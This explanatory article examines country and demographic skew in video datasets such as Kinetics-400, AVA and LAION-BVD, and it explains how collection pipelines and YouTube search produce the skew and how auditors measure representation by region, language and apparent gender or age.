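# Country and demographic bias in AI models trained on film, television and online video

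## How film, television and YouTube videos become training data

In action recognition, a branch of computer vision, a model names what a person in a video clip is doing, usually by choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "shaking hands" or "mopping floor". Models learn from example clips, most of which come from films, television and YouTube, where some countries appear far more often than others. People in different places perform the same action differently. Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020), in *AViD Dataset*, show frames of people greeting one another in four countries and argue that a model would miss many of these greetings unless its training video came from all over the world.

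The frames are only an illustration, but a real class list supports the point. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) lists all 400 classes of Kinetics-400, a YouTube dataset from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The list includes shaking hands, hugging and kissing, but not greeting, bowing or pressing the palms together. A model that can only choose from this list cannot label a bow correctly.

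A video-derived dataset is a training set made of clips, frames, sound or transcripts taken from existing video. Its makers usually rely on opportunistic collection, which means gathering what is easy to find and download, with no plan for sampling countries or people. Developers use the biggest of these sets for pre-training, a first round of training on general material, and then fine-tune the model on a smaller set for the task at hand. A hospital's fall detector may therefore have been pre-trained on YouTube clips that neither the hospital nor the vendor has looked at.

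Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Using a model in a new country is one common cause. The shift may reduce accuracy a lot in one place and not at all in another, and a single average hides this. A disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each region or group, and the accuracy gap is the difference between two of those results in percentage points. The representation ratio measures the data itself, as a region's share of the dataset divided by its share of a reference population. A region with 20% of the world's people and 2% of the clips has a ratio of 0.1.

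### From film clips to web-scale collections

At first, researchers filmed their own examples. *The Datasets Behind Human Action Recognition in Computer Vision Research* (Gutha, 2025) surveyed 1,320 papers from three leading conferences and the 967 datasets those papers used. One of the older datasets, Weizmann, consists of nine people each performing ten actions, such as walking and running. Existing films offered far more variety, and researchers did not have to pay to produce them.

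In 2008 the French institute INRIA released Hollywood Human Actions, a set of short clips from popular films. Its classes include handshaking, hugging, kissing, answering a phone and getting out of a car. Hollywood2 followed a year later with 12 action classes from 69 films. The researchers found clips by automatically aligning film scripts with the video and searching the text for actions. This method requires an available script in a language the text classifier can process, so it presumably favoured English-language films.

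The HMDB51 dataset, from 2011, contains about 7,000 clips in 51 classes, taken from sources ranging from digitised films to YouTube (Kuehne and colleagues, *HMDB*, 2012). According to Gutha, students chose what to include, relying largely on their own idea of an everyday action. Their choices included chewing and hand-waving, but also drawing a sword and shooting a bow. The dataset is still widely used. The Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page counted 5,336 citations by November 2025, and only one other dataset in Gutha's survey was used more often.

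In *AVA*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2017) set out to build an international collection of films. They listed top actors of many nationalities, searched YouTube for each name, and took up to 2,000 results per search. They kept only videos that YouTube had tagged as film or television, that ran for more than 30 minutes, and that had been online for at least a year with at least 1,000 views. They then removed black-and-white, animated and low-resolution material, and labelled minutes 15 to 30 of each of the remaining 430 films. These rules, though individually reasonable, together favour countries with a large commercial film industry and internationally known stars. Gu and colleagues describe their method as sampling from large film industries.

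Gu and colleagues also make a good case for using film, because it captures ordinary actions in passing. Someone opens a door in almost every film, whereas a YouTube video tagged "opening a door" probably shows something odd about the door. However, the actions in films are performed by actors, and Gu and colleagues concede that film depicts action in a biased way, for instance by gender.

YouTube displaced film as the main source because there was so much more of it. UCF101, from 2012 and still the most used set in Gutha's survey, has 13,320 clips from only 2,500 videos; seven of the clips, for example, show the same person brushing their hair. The early YouTube sets leaned towards sport, which is easy to find and download, and away from dull household activity, which few people upload. Kinetics-400 then took each of its 306,245 clips from a different video. HowTo100M, from 2019, has 136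 million clips and no human labelling. Its text comes from automatic speech recognition, so a model can learn little from a silent demonstration or one in a language that the recogniser transcribes badly.

The sets behind current video models are even larger. These models include video-language models, which answer questions about video in text, and text-to-video models, which generate video from a written description. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) lists the main public sets with their sources and adds a new one, with 13.5 million hours of video almost entirely from YouTube. Four of the listed sets, Panda-70M, Koala-36M, VidGen and VAST-27M, all take their video from HD-VILA-100M, which draws on 3.3 million YouTube videos, so any country missing from HD-VILA-100M is also missing from those four.

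| Dataset | Year | Source of the video | Size | Where the labels or captions come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood2 | 2009 | 69 films | 3,669 clips | Film scripts aligned with the video |
| HMDB51 | 2011 | Films and online video | 6,766 clips | Human annotators |
| AVA | 2017 | 430 films found on YouTube | 430 segments of 15 minutes | Crowd workers |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | YouTube | 306,245 clips | Crowd workers |
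| HowTo100M | 2019 | YouTube | 136 million clips | Speech recognition |
| Panda-70M | 2024 | YouTube, through HD-VILA-100M | 70.7 million clips | Captioning models |
| OpenHumanVid | 2024 | Films, series and documentaries | 52.3 million clips | Captioning models |

Video datasets of human activity now reach a million hours, the size of *HumanNet* (2026). *HumanNet* uses "diversity of viewpoint" to mean having both first-person and third-person cameras, and states that it does not aim for perfect uniformity. *OmniHuman* (2026), a dataset for training video generators, includes films and television among its eight types of content, and up to 80% of its speech is in English.

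Film has also come back as a main source. For *OpenHumanVid*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) started with 105,000 hours of material, including 5,192 films, 4,289 television series and 192 documentaries. They chose it because professional productions are better lit and better shot than web video. The material runs from the 1920s to the present and covers 58 languages, though that count doesn't show how many hours each language has. Automatic filters for brightness, blur, motion and an aesthetic score, followed by checks on the people in shot, then cut 52.3 million clips to 13.2 million. It is unknown whether some countries' productions lost more than others.

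Nobody appears to have published a count of production countries for Hollywood2, HMDB51, AVA or OpenHumanVid. Anyone could make one for Hollywood2 in an afternoon, since its list of 69 films is public. HMDB51 would be much harder because its clips came from so many places. Some film datasets are better documented. Huang, Xiong and colleagues' supplement to *MovieNet* lists the metadata and gives statistics on the films, and an auditor of that dataset should start there.

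### The Kinetics-400 pipeline, step by step

Kinetics-400 is a useful example because its construction is unusually well documented and a country or group can drop out of the dataset at every stage.

Kay and colleagues began with a list of action classes, so an action missing from the list was left out of the dataset, however many YouTube videos showed it. No ready-made list existed, so they combined classes from earlier datasets, including HMDB51 and UCF101, with file titles from motion-capture collections and suggestions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Eighteen of the resulting classes involve snow or ice. Passing an American football has two classes, one for games and one for outside them. There are classes for carving pumpkins, hunting for Easter eggs, decorating Christmas trees, and eating burgers, doughnuts, hot dogs and spaghetti, but none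 for eating rice. The 22 musical instruments do not include the sitar, oud or erhu, and the dhol, a South Asian drum with its own class in UCF101, was dropped. The list is not purely Western, since it includes tai chi, capoeira, cricket and making sushi.

Such lists tend to grow out of earlier lists and whatever their compilers happen to think of. Gutha found only two papers among the 1,320 that tried to define what an action is. Piergiovanni and Ryoo give some indication of how much a list can miss. They gathered video in many languages and asked annotators to label some 500,000 clips, with suggestions from a model trained on Kinetics. The annotators chose "other" for about 100,000 clips, in part surely because the model suggested the wrong class, and the figure is not broken down by country. But the annotators' own descriptions also yielded 159 actions missing from the starting list, which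 was already longer than that of Kinetics.

The next step was to find videos by matching their titles against the list. This works only if someone has filmed the action, uploaded it to YouTube and given it a title with matching words. People in mainland China, where the government blocks YouTube, mostly post elsewhere. A search for "frying vegetables" misses a video that a cook in Lahore has titled in Urdu. Piergiovanni and Ryoo attribute the large North American share of Kinetics to this combination of YouTube and English queries. The dataset's later history supports them, because Latin America's share rose when its makers added Spanish and Portuguese queries for the next editions.

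A matching video might be several minutes long but show the action for only a few seconds. To find those seconds, Kay and colleagues used image classifiers that Google had trained on how people used its image search. When many users search for "climbing tree" and respond to certain pictures, those pictures become training examples for a tree-climbing classifier. The classifier scored individual frames of each video, and the pipeline cut a ten-second clip centred on each of the two highest-scoring frames. This method worked best with class names ending in "-ing", because English speakers are more likely to search for "brushing hair" than "brushed hair".

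At this stage, the standard for what an action looks like comes from the judgments of people who searched for images with English phrases. If a local way of performing the action scores low, the ten-second clip may come from the wrong part of the video. Kay and colleagues considered whether the classifiers might narrow the dataset's visual variety and were not very worried. They argued that the title had already established that the video was about the action, and that a clip contains hundreds of frames besides the highest-scoring one. This is a fair answer when the classifier finds roughly the right moment, but it does not cover cases where the classifier misses the local form altogether, and they report no test of that.

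Mechanical Turk workers then watched each clip without sound and answered whether they could see a human performing the named action. A clip needed three "yes" votes out of at most five, and three "no" votes in a row removed it immediately. Each batch of 20 clips included two with known answers, and workers who got fewer than half of these right saw a warning. These checks catch careless workers, but they don't correct for a careful worker who votes "no" because they have never seen the local form of an action and can't hear any narration that might explain it.

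Majority voting amplifies differences in how often workers recognise an action. Suppose five workers vote independently on each clip, and a clip needs at least three "yes" votes to enter the dataset. If each worker has a 90% chance of recognising a familiar form of the action, the clip has about a 99% chance of being included. If each has only a 30% chance of recognising an unfamiliar form, the chance of inclusion falls to about 16%. A threefold difference in recognition therefore becomes a sixfold difference in inclusion. These figures are invented, since Kay and colleagues do not say where their workers lived or how votes varied with a clip's origin, but the same calculation applies to any vote of this kind.

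To save money, the team also dropped whole classes if their success rate was below a threshold, typically 50% at the start, after workers had judged 20 clips. An action that English titles describe loosely would have a low success rate even if good videos of it existed. Narrow names did better than broad ones. "Riding mule", for example, brought in far less irrelevant video than "riding".

The team cleaned the dataset last. They kept one clip per video, removed near-duplicates, and merged, split or deleted classes that a trained model kept confusing. They also used the model to rank the clips in each class from most to least typical, and focused their final manual check on the lowest-ranked clips, where most of the errors were. A rare regional variant would tend to rank low too. A person still decided whether to keep it, so it might survive, but it faced more scrutiny than a typical clip.

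Kay and colleagues checked the finished dataset for gender, age and racial bias, but not for country bias. They judged that in 340 of the 400 classes, neither gender dominated or gender was mostly impossible to determine, and they found little evidence that imbalance in the rest hurt the classifier. They examined age and race more briefly and also found little bias, except in a few cases such as crying, where the model did badly on anyone who was not a baby. They described all of these findings as preliminary.

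The dataset kept changing after its release because DeepMind published a list of YouTube addresses and time intervals, and each research group has to download the videos itself. Piergiovanni and Ryoo report that by 2020 more than 10% of the Kinetics-400 videos were no longer on YouTube, and others were unavailable in some countries. Models trained on the remaining videos did steadily worse. Two laboratories that report using Kinetics-400 may have used different videos, depending on when and where they downloaded them. An audit should therefore examine the copy used to train the model rather than the published list.

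### What YouTube search leaves out

The Kinetics team at DeepMind could use internal tools because Google owns both DeepMind and YouTube. Most other collectors have to use YouTube's public search API, which returns at most 500 videos per query. The Google team behind AVA took up to 2,000. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, tested the API by running eleven queries every week for six months in 2024. To get around the limit, they made a separate request for each publication date, which let them collect up to 500 videos per date.

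YouTube searches returned far fewer old videos than recent ones. For "Ukraine war" and for "mukbang", a genre in which people eat large meals on camera, a search returned about 450 videos a day for the most recent 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer a day for anything older. Most or all of the missing videos were still on YouTube. Similarly, the day after the European Parliament elections of June 2024, a search covering the previous month returned 2,105 videos that matched the topic, but the same search ten weeks later returned only 500.

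Results were also unstable. A search for mukbang videos from a single week found 2,407. The same search, repeated a week later for the same dates, returned only 775 of those, plus 1,510 new ones. When results were sorted by "relevance", the default, many had nothing to do with the query. Only 17% of the videos returned for "European Parliament election" mentioned the subject in their title, description or tags, and some were about India's general election, which took place at around the same time.

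It is less clear what determines which videos stay findable. Rieder and colleagues found that popular videos did not last longer in search results, contrary to their expectations. In the election case, half of the ten most-viewed videos eventually dropped out. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025), a separate audit they cite, repeated identical queries every five days for about three months and found signs that popularity plays a part.

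Neither audit measured countries, so the implications for geography are inferred. A team that runs its searches once, in January, will get mostly videos from December and January, showing winter in the north, summer in the south, and whichever festivals fall in those weeks. Harvests and sports seasons from the rest of the year will barely appear. The limit of 500 should exclude the most videos on broad English queries, where uploaders from the whole world compete for the same places. Narrow queries seem to lose less. For three European politicians, Rieder and colleagues found little or no loss of older videos when they sorted by date instead of relevance, so specific searches in a local language may be more complete than a translated general one. They also advise repeating searches, because searching ten times in a row raised one day's results for "chatgpt" from 456 videos to 773. Few published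 studies state which ordering they used, and many omit the date of the search, so an auditor cannot work out how these choices affected most existing datasets.

### Three kinds of skew

The simplest kind of skew is having too few videos from a place. Title matching in English, search limits and deletion all cause it. An auditor can detect it by counting videos if their origins are recorded, and collecting more videos can in principle correct it.

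A country can also have many videos made by outsiders. Kinetics-400 contains 1,104 clips of people riding elephants and 716 of people riding camels. Nobody has published who the riders are, but many were very probably on holiday. Location data would not show whether they were. A geotag is a location that the uploader chooses to attach to a video and can edit, according to YouTube documentation quoted in Piergiovanni and Ryoo's supplement. The upload location is the platform's estimate of where the video was uploaded from. If a German tourist films a market in Mombasa and posts the video from home, the geotag may be Kenya and the upload location Germany, but neither shows whether anyone in the video lives in Kenya. A film's production country has a similar limitation, since it records who made the film and may not match the country of the people it depicts.

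Labels can also introduce bias when they fit only one culture. Even when the video is local, plentiful and made by local people, an unsuitable class list or annotators' mistakes can lead to wrong labels. Captioning models now do much of this work, and whatever they fail to recognise is missing from millions of captions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on such models may limit how rich the descriptions are, and that their data may not fully capture how actions and expressions vary between cultures. Collecting more video does not fix this. If someone added ten thousand clips of people bowing in Japan to Kinetics-400, annotators using the present list would have to reject them or file them under something else.

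## Measuring which countries and people a video dataset contains

Finding out which countries a dataset lacks requires counting the videos from each one, and the count depends heavily on how videos are assigned to countries. Piergiovanni and Ryoo report that Kinetics-400 is 96.2% North American by geotag but 59.0% by upload location.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what "from a country" means: that someone filmed the video there, that someone uploaded it there, or that people who live there made it.
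2. Choose a signal, such as a geotag or a language tag, that comes as close as possible to that meaning.
3. Report how many videos lack the signal.
4. Choose a reference population.
5. Compute each region's representation ratio, and give the number of clips beside it.

The right way to define a video's country depends on the use. For a hospital in Nairobi buying a fall detector, the place of filming matters most because it affects which beds, floors and clothes appear in the picture. For gestures or speech, who the people are matters more. No widely available signal reliably records where a video was filmed or who is in it, so auditors use proxies.

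### Geotags and upload location

Piergiovanni and Ryoo took geotags from YouTube's public API, converted the coordinates to countries, and grouped the countries into five regions. Only about 8% of the videos had a geotag. After Piergiovanni and Ryoo posted the first version of their paper, the Kinetics team sent them estimates of upload location from YouTube's internal data. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) includes the same estimates, which cover about 90% of the videos. The table gives the percentage of videos from each region, counting only videos that have a location. HACS and HVU are two other large action datasets, and AViD is the one Piergiovanni and Ryoo built.

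| Dataset | Signal | North America | Latin America | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | Geotag | 96.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Kinetics-400 | Upload location | 59.0 | 3.4 | 21.4 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Kinetics-600 | Geotag | 87.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Kinetics-600 | Upload location | 59.1 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Kinetics-700 | Upload location | 56.8 | 7.6 | 19.6 | 11.5 | 1.0 |
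| Kinetics-700-2020 | Upload location | 56.6 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| HACS | Geotag | 91.4 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| HVU | Geotag | 86.4 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| AViD | Geotag | 32.5 | 18.6 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 8.7 |

Much of the gap between upload locations and geotags probably comes from differences in who adds geotags. North America accounts for 59.1% of the videos in Kinetics-600 by upload location, but 87.3% of the geotags. If the upload locations are right, a North American video is nearly five times as likely to carry a geotag as a video from elsewhere. Collecting more geotags would not fix this, because the same kinds of uploader would supply them.

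Assigning all of the missing locations to one region, then none of them, shows how much they matter. Geotags cover 8% of the videos in Kinetics-400, so North America's share could be anything from 8% to almost 100%. Upload locations cover 90% of the videos in Kinetics-700-2020, so North America's share must lie between 51% and 61%, and Africa's between 0.9% and 10.9%. The upload figures are therefore far more useful, even though they don't show where the videos were filmed.

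HACS and HVU have only geotags, so their North American shares are probably too high, perhaps by as much as those of Kinetics. The rows for HVU and Kinetics-600 look alike because many of HVU's videos are also in Kinetics-600, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as independent findings. AViD has better geotag coverage, at about 75% of its videos, and some of the contrast between it and the YouTube datasets must come from that difference.

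Published figures need checking too. Piergiovanni and Ryoo's appendix has a table of raw counts labelled "Kinetics-400", in which 32,767 of the 37,644 videos with a location are North American. That is 87.0%, whereas the percentage given for Kinetics-400 is 96.2%. The table's total, including videos with no location, is 460,289, but Kinetics-400 only ever had 306,245 clips. Kinetics-600 started with 482,622, of which Smaira and colleagues could still find 456,979 in October 2020. The counts almost certainly belong to Kinetics-600, and so does the 8% coverage figure, since 37,644 is 8.2% of 460,289. That leaves no published counts to support the 96.2% figure for Kinetics-400.

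Smaira and colleagues' figures have a smaller problem. Their Kinetics-400 column adds up to 97.2%, while the columns for the three later editions each add up to 100%. The error is probably in the share for Oceania, which they put at 0.8% in Kinetics-400 and 3.7% in Kinetics-600. A Kinetics-400 share of 3.6% would bring the total to 100%. The error hardly affects the North American figure.

### Language tags, spoken language and captions

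Only Google can look up where videos were uploaded from, so researchers often use language instead. YouTube does not assign a language to every video. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) reports that a channel's owner can set a default language and a country, but both settings are optional. It describes the country setting as useful for professional channels but unreliable in a random sample. Some channels also re-upload other people's videos from abroad.

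Hochlehnert and colleagues report that 97.1% of the videos in LAION-BVD, the 13.5-million-hour collection, come from YouTube, 2.0% from Dailymotion and 0.9% from Vimeo. Only 58.2% of the videos have a language tag. About half of those are in English, followed by Spanish (9%), Russian (8%) and Japanese (5%). English therefore makes up between about 29% and 71% of the whole collection, depending on the languages of the untagged videos. Hochlehnert and colleagues call the dataset "strongly multilingual" but warn that it may represent languages and regions unevenly. They give no breakdown by country.

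Tags are even less informative when fewer videos have them. *MM-Soc* (2024), a benchmark built on social media, describes a collection of 1.96 million YouTube videos in which only 16.45% have a default language. Of these, 85.3% are in English, but that percentage doesn't cover the roughly five in six videos without a default language.

Language-detection software can be unreliable on video titles and descriptions. In *Web Video in Numbers* (2017), it gave no result for most of the videos on each platform studied. In a large collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, it identified Breton, which has perhaps a couple of hundred thousand speakers, as the second most common language after English, presumably because it misread short titles.

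Detecting the spoken language works better, but the results depend on the confidence cut-off. McGrady and colleagues ran OpenAI's speech model Whisper on 246,381 randomly chosen YouTube videos, and it labelled 38% of them as English. They had people with a strong command of each language listen to 90 videos, spread across Whisper's confidence scores. For each language, they set the cut-off at the lowest score where at least 75% of the videos were in that language and no more than 10% were in another. Only 36% of the videos labelled English passed, or about 14% of the full sample. Hindi's share of the sample fell from 11% to 7%. The true English share may well lie between 14% and 38%, since the cut-off also removes English speech that is hard to hear. Auditors who report a language share should also report the cut-off they used.

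Even a perfect language label gives only a rough idea of the country. A video in Spanish could come from Madrid or Lima, and a narrator in Delhi may speak English. Language does help show whether locals or visitors made the material, which geotags cannot show. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *REVISE*, describe a free tool for finding skews in image datasets. They applied it to Flickr photographs from 196 countries and compared the language of each photo's text with the national languages of the place it showed. By their estimate, visitors took most of the photographs in about 47% of the countries, especially in poorer regions. They call the method an imperfect proxy, and it is less reliable where visitors and locals share a language. The same comparison would work on geotagged video.

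Titles and captions sometimes name a place. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for using these names to assign countries to images in a dataset. A language model picks out place names in the caption, a database supplies the closest matches with their countries, and the model then chooses a country. This handles ambiguous names like Cambridge, which is in both Britain and the United States, and Buffalo, which may be an animal. On 5,000 real captions that Basu and colleagues had labelled by hand, the method had a precision of 0.91 (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of the places it found). It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies. Matching words against the database alone did far worse, with a precision of 0.24 on a test set covering places worldwide.

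The larger difficulty is that 55% to 60% of the captions named no place. Some subjects were affected more than others. In one dataset, 83% of the captions mentioning a kitchen had no location, compared with 20% of those mentioning a flag. Among the English captions that did name a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48.0%, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%.

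Basu and colleagues studied still images, and nobody seems to have profiled a large video dataset this way. It should be possible when a dataset includes the uploaders' titles and descriptions. Captions written by a model are a poor substitute. For LAION-BVD, Hochlehnert and colleagues used a small model to describe each clip in 20 words or fewer, and a model given only the frames will seldom identify the town.

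### From shares to ratios

Shares are hard to interpret without a baseline, so the table below compares each region's share of the videos in Kinetics-700-2020, by upload location, with its share of the world's population, using United Nations projections for 2025.

| Region | Share of located clips | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 56.6% | 4.7% | 12 |
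| Oceania | 3.5% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Europe | 19.5% | 9.0% | 2.2 |
| Latin America | 7.7% | 8.1% | 0.95 |
| Asia | 11.7% | 58.7% | 0.20 |
| Africa | 1.0% | 18.8% | 0.05 |

North America has more than 200 times as many clips per person as Africa. Even if every video without a location came from Africa, Africa's ratio would still be only about 0.6.

The number of clips matters as well as the ratio. Kinetics-700-2020 has about 648,000 clips, so about 583,000 have a location and about 5,800 of those are from Africa. If the clips were spread evenly over the 700 classes, each class would have about eight from Africa and 470 from North America. A model would have very little African material to learn from in any class, and many classes may have none.

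Smaira and colleagues published figures by continent but not by country, so most of the Asian clips could come from two or three countries. A dataset can also be skewed within a country. Wang and colleagues found that in BDD100K, a set of driving videos uploaded by drivers, the richest New York postcodes had far more images than the rest, both per square mile and per resident.

A dataset can be compared with references other than world population. For a product used in three countries, the sensible reference is its expected users in those countries. For particular objects or scenes, it may be how common they are in each country. Basu and colleagues compared image counts with real-world figures for eight things, including houses, cars and beaches, because a landlocked country, for example, would be expected to have few beach images. They called a country overrepresented if the ratio between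 the two was at least 1.5 and underrepresented if it was below 1/1.5. About a third of countries were overrepresented and another third underrepresented. In all three English datasets they studied, countries with larger economies tended to have more images, with a rank correlation of about 0.82.

### Measuring concentration with one number

Researchers often want one number for a whole dataset, and the two they have used in this field are easy to misread.

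The Gini coefficient measures inequality. If xᵢ is the number of videos from country i, n is the number of countries and x̄ is the average per country, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every country has the same number of videos and approaches 1 when a single country has them all. It doesn't depend on which country has the most. Across the six regions in the table above, Kinetics-700-2020 has a Gini coefficient of 0.55. A dataset that matched the world's population would score 0.56, because most people live in Asia. The coefficient can therefore show whether a collection is becoming more or less concentrated, but not whether it represents the world's population.

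The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution across countries or regions is from another. Moving a share s over a distance d counts as s × d, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. The result depends on the distances chosen between places. In the simplest version, every pair of regions is at distance 1, and the result is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. By this measure, Kinetics-700-2020 is 0.65 from world population, which means that matching world population would require replacing 65% of the located clips with clips from elsewhere.

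Piergiovanni and Ryoo measured the distance to a uniform distribution, in which every country has an equal share, and they admit that the assumption is debatable. One argument for it is that a model needs as many examples to learn a local way of doing things in a small country as in a large one. But a uniform target also gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as many videos as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

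The published calculation also appears to differ from its description. Six of the eight published distances equal, to three decimal places, the average gap between the five regions' shares and 20%. This suggests that the target is an equal share for each region rather than for each country, so Asia and North America should each have a fifth. AViD does very well by this standard, with a distance of 0.052, but about half of its videos with known locations would have to change region to match the distribution of world population.

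The most quoted figure for Kinetics-400, a North American share of 96.2%, also doesn't match the distance in the dataset's geotag row. A 96.2% share would give a distance of 0.305, but the row lists 0.284, which fits a share of about 91%. Either the share or the distance is probably a mistake, and nobody outside the project can tell which because the raw counts are missing. The 59.0% figure is safer to cite.

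### Counting the makers instead of the people filmed

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) conducted the widest survey of video datasets, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. They audited nearly 4,000 public datasets, including 104 video datasets from 2009 to 2024 with 1.13 million hours of material, and found that 71% of the video data came from YouTube.

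One study of video, speech and text datasets recorded which organisations released each dataset and the country where each organisation has its headquarters. The 101 organisations behind the video datasets were in 23 countries. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was high at 0.74, though lower than for speech (0.86) or text (0.92). Datasets from North American and European organisations accounted for 60% of the video hours, and those from African and South American organisations for less than 0.2%.

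The number of countries has risen every year, but the Gini coefficients have not changed significantly since 2013. The spread for video became somewhat more even, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 104 datasets, a modest improvement would be hard to detect, so this result does not prove that nothing has changed. Longpre and colleagues also note that they could not measure how often people use each dataset or what private datasets contain.

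These figures record where a dataset's makers are headquartered, not who appears in the videos. AViD is an American dataset by this method because two American universities made it, although two-thirds of its located videos come from outside North America. Longpre and colleagues use headquarters to estimate a country's influence over how datasets are made. That is reasonable, because the makers choose the class list and the search terms, and those choices shaped Kinetics from the start.

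The audit also includes video with no country of origin. VidProM, released in 2024, has nearly 7 million clips generated by AI models. Any skew in them comes from the models' training data and from the people who wrote the prompts.

### How much of the skew is YouTube's own

Kinetics is 57% North American. Smaira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that most of YouTube may come from North America and that they used English queries from the start. If the first is true, Kinetics might be a fair sample of YouTube. This section examines YouTube's make-up, and a later section covers the effect of adding query languages.

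YouTube publishes no breakdown by country. *Characterizing Video Responses in Social Networks* (2008), an early attempt at one, used the country in each user's profile. It covered only video responses, which were videos posted in answer to other videos, and found that users in five countries had uploaded 76.8% of them, a figure now of historical interest only.

A random sample would be the best baseline, and researchers have found a way to draw one without YouTube's help. Every video has an 11-character identifier. A search for the first few characters, in a particular format, returns up to 20 videos whose identifiers begin with those characters followed by a dash. Searching for random characters therefore produces a nearly random sample. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) checked this method against a slower, more thorough one. Using language detection on the soundtracks,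 they found that about 20.1% of YouTube's videos at the end of 2022 were in English, 7.6% in Hindi, 6.2% in Spanish and 4.2% in Russian.

Only a fifth of YouTube's videos were in English in 2022, so it is very unlikely that 57% came from North America. North America would also have had to upload most of the music and silent footage. LAION-BVD also appears to have a larger share of English videos than YouTube. Half of its tagged videos are in English, but that figure is not quite comparable with a fifth of all YouTube videos, because many untagged videos have no speech. The ranking of languages is better evidence, since Hindi comes second on YouTube but is not among the four languages that Hochlehnert and colleagues name. They found their videos through links on ordinary web pages, and people probably post few links to the short clips that make up much of Hindi YouTube.

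The languages in a video dataset depend heavily on when it was collected. In the later random sample by McGrady and colleagues, about 24% of the English videos dated from 2017 or earlier, but only 1.3% of the Hindi ones did. More than half of the Hindi videos dated from 2023 alone, which they attribute largely to India's 2020 ban on TikTok. When Kay and colleagues built Kinetics-400 in 2017, there was little Hindi video to find, however they searched. Much more is available now, so scarcity would not justify a lack of Hindi video in a dataset collected today.

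Common filters can also skew the mix of languages in a dataset. Accepting only videos longer than a minute keeps about 60% of English videos but only 31% of Hindi ones. A minimum of 1,000 views keeps around 15% of each, while a minimum of 10,000 keeps 3.7% of the English videos and 2.5% of the Hindi ones. An auditor can use figures like these to estimate a filter's effect, even when the dataset's makers kept no record of the rejected videos.

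Popular videos make a poor baseline. Zuckerman and McGrady argue in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (2026) that researchers know YouTube mainly through the small part its recommendations favour, and wrongly assume the rest is similar. *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)* (2025) covers the lists of trending videos in 104 regions, where the most common languages after English are Arabic and Spanish. Each region has its own list, so a language spoken in many countries is counted many times. This weighting is close to the uniform target discussed above, and it gives a very different mix of languages from a random sample.

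A census of channels might eventually provide the missing country figures. *TUBE-CENSUS* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) used old copies of web pages in the Internet Archive to list more than 106 million YouTube channels, which account for about 30% to 36% of all videos. It doesn't report the channels' countries, and channels with more subscribers tend to appear in the archive more often. Kinetics exaggerates a skew that YouTube already had, but nobody can yet measure how much of the skew comes from each.

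### Apparent gender, age and skin tone

The people in a dataset and the countries it covers need to be measured separately, because a dataset could be well balanced by skin tone and still contain almost nobody from Africa or South Asia. Wang and colleagues compared skin tone, rated on a six-point scale, with location in COCO, a widely used image dataset. They found that 58.2% of the images showing people with darker skin came from North America and Europe.

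Annotators watching a clip can only record how someone looks, so careful audits report apparent gender and apparent age. Annotators often have to guess even these. In OpenImages, another large image dataset, Wang and colleagues found many people who were too small in the picture to judge their gender. Annotators had labelled 69% of them male anyway, particularly on sports fields. An audit should let annotators answer "cannot tell" and report how often they do.

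Counts alone can also miss how a dataset portrays people. Men and women appeared about equally often with an organ in OpenImages, but the men were usually playing it, while the women were often standing nearby. This difference matters more than the totals for action recognition, because a model learns who performs an action from the clips that show it.

Labelling by hand is slow, so auditors of large datasets turn to software, which makes mistakes of its own. If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction. Let t be the proportion of people in a group whom the classifier correctly puts in it, f the proportion of everyone else whom it wrongly puts there, and p the share it reports. The estimated true share is

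(p − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of people over 65 and mislabels 5% of younger people as over 65. If it labels 8% of the people in a dataset as over 65, the true share is about 5.5%.

The correction fails when error rates differ between regions and the auditor uses one average. In another invented example, 10% of the people in each of two regions are over 65. The classifier recognises 80% of them in one region and 50% in the other, and wrongly flags 3% of younger people in both. The measured shares would be 10.7% and 7.7%, although the true shares are equal. Error rates are quite likely to differ in this way when software is trained on skewed data, so the auditor needs hand-labelled clips from every region, and a random sample of the whole dataset may not supply enough. A random sample of 1,000 located clips from Kinetics-700-2020 would contain about ten from Africa.

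Some datasets can't be checked with a face classifier. Piergiovanni and Ryoo blurred every face they could detect in AViD to protect people's privacy, and they removed actions that depend on the face, such as smiling. An auditor can still judge skin tone from hands or arms, and sometimes gender or age from clothing and posture.

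## Testing action recognition region by region

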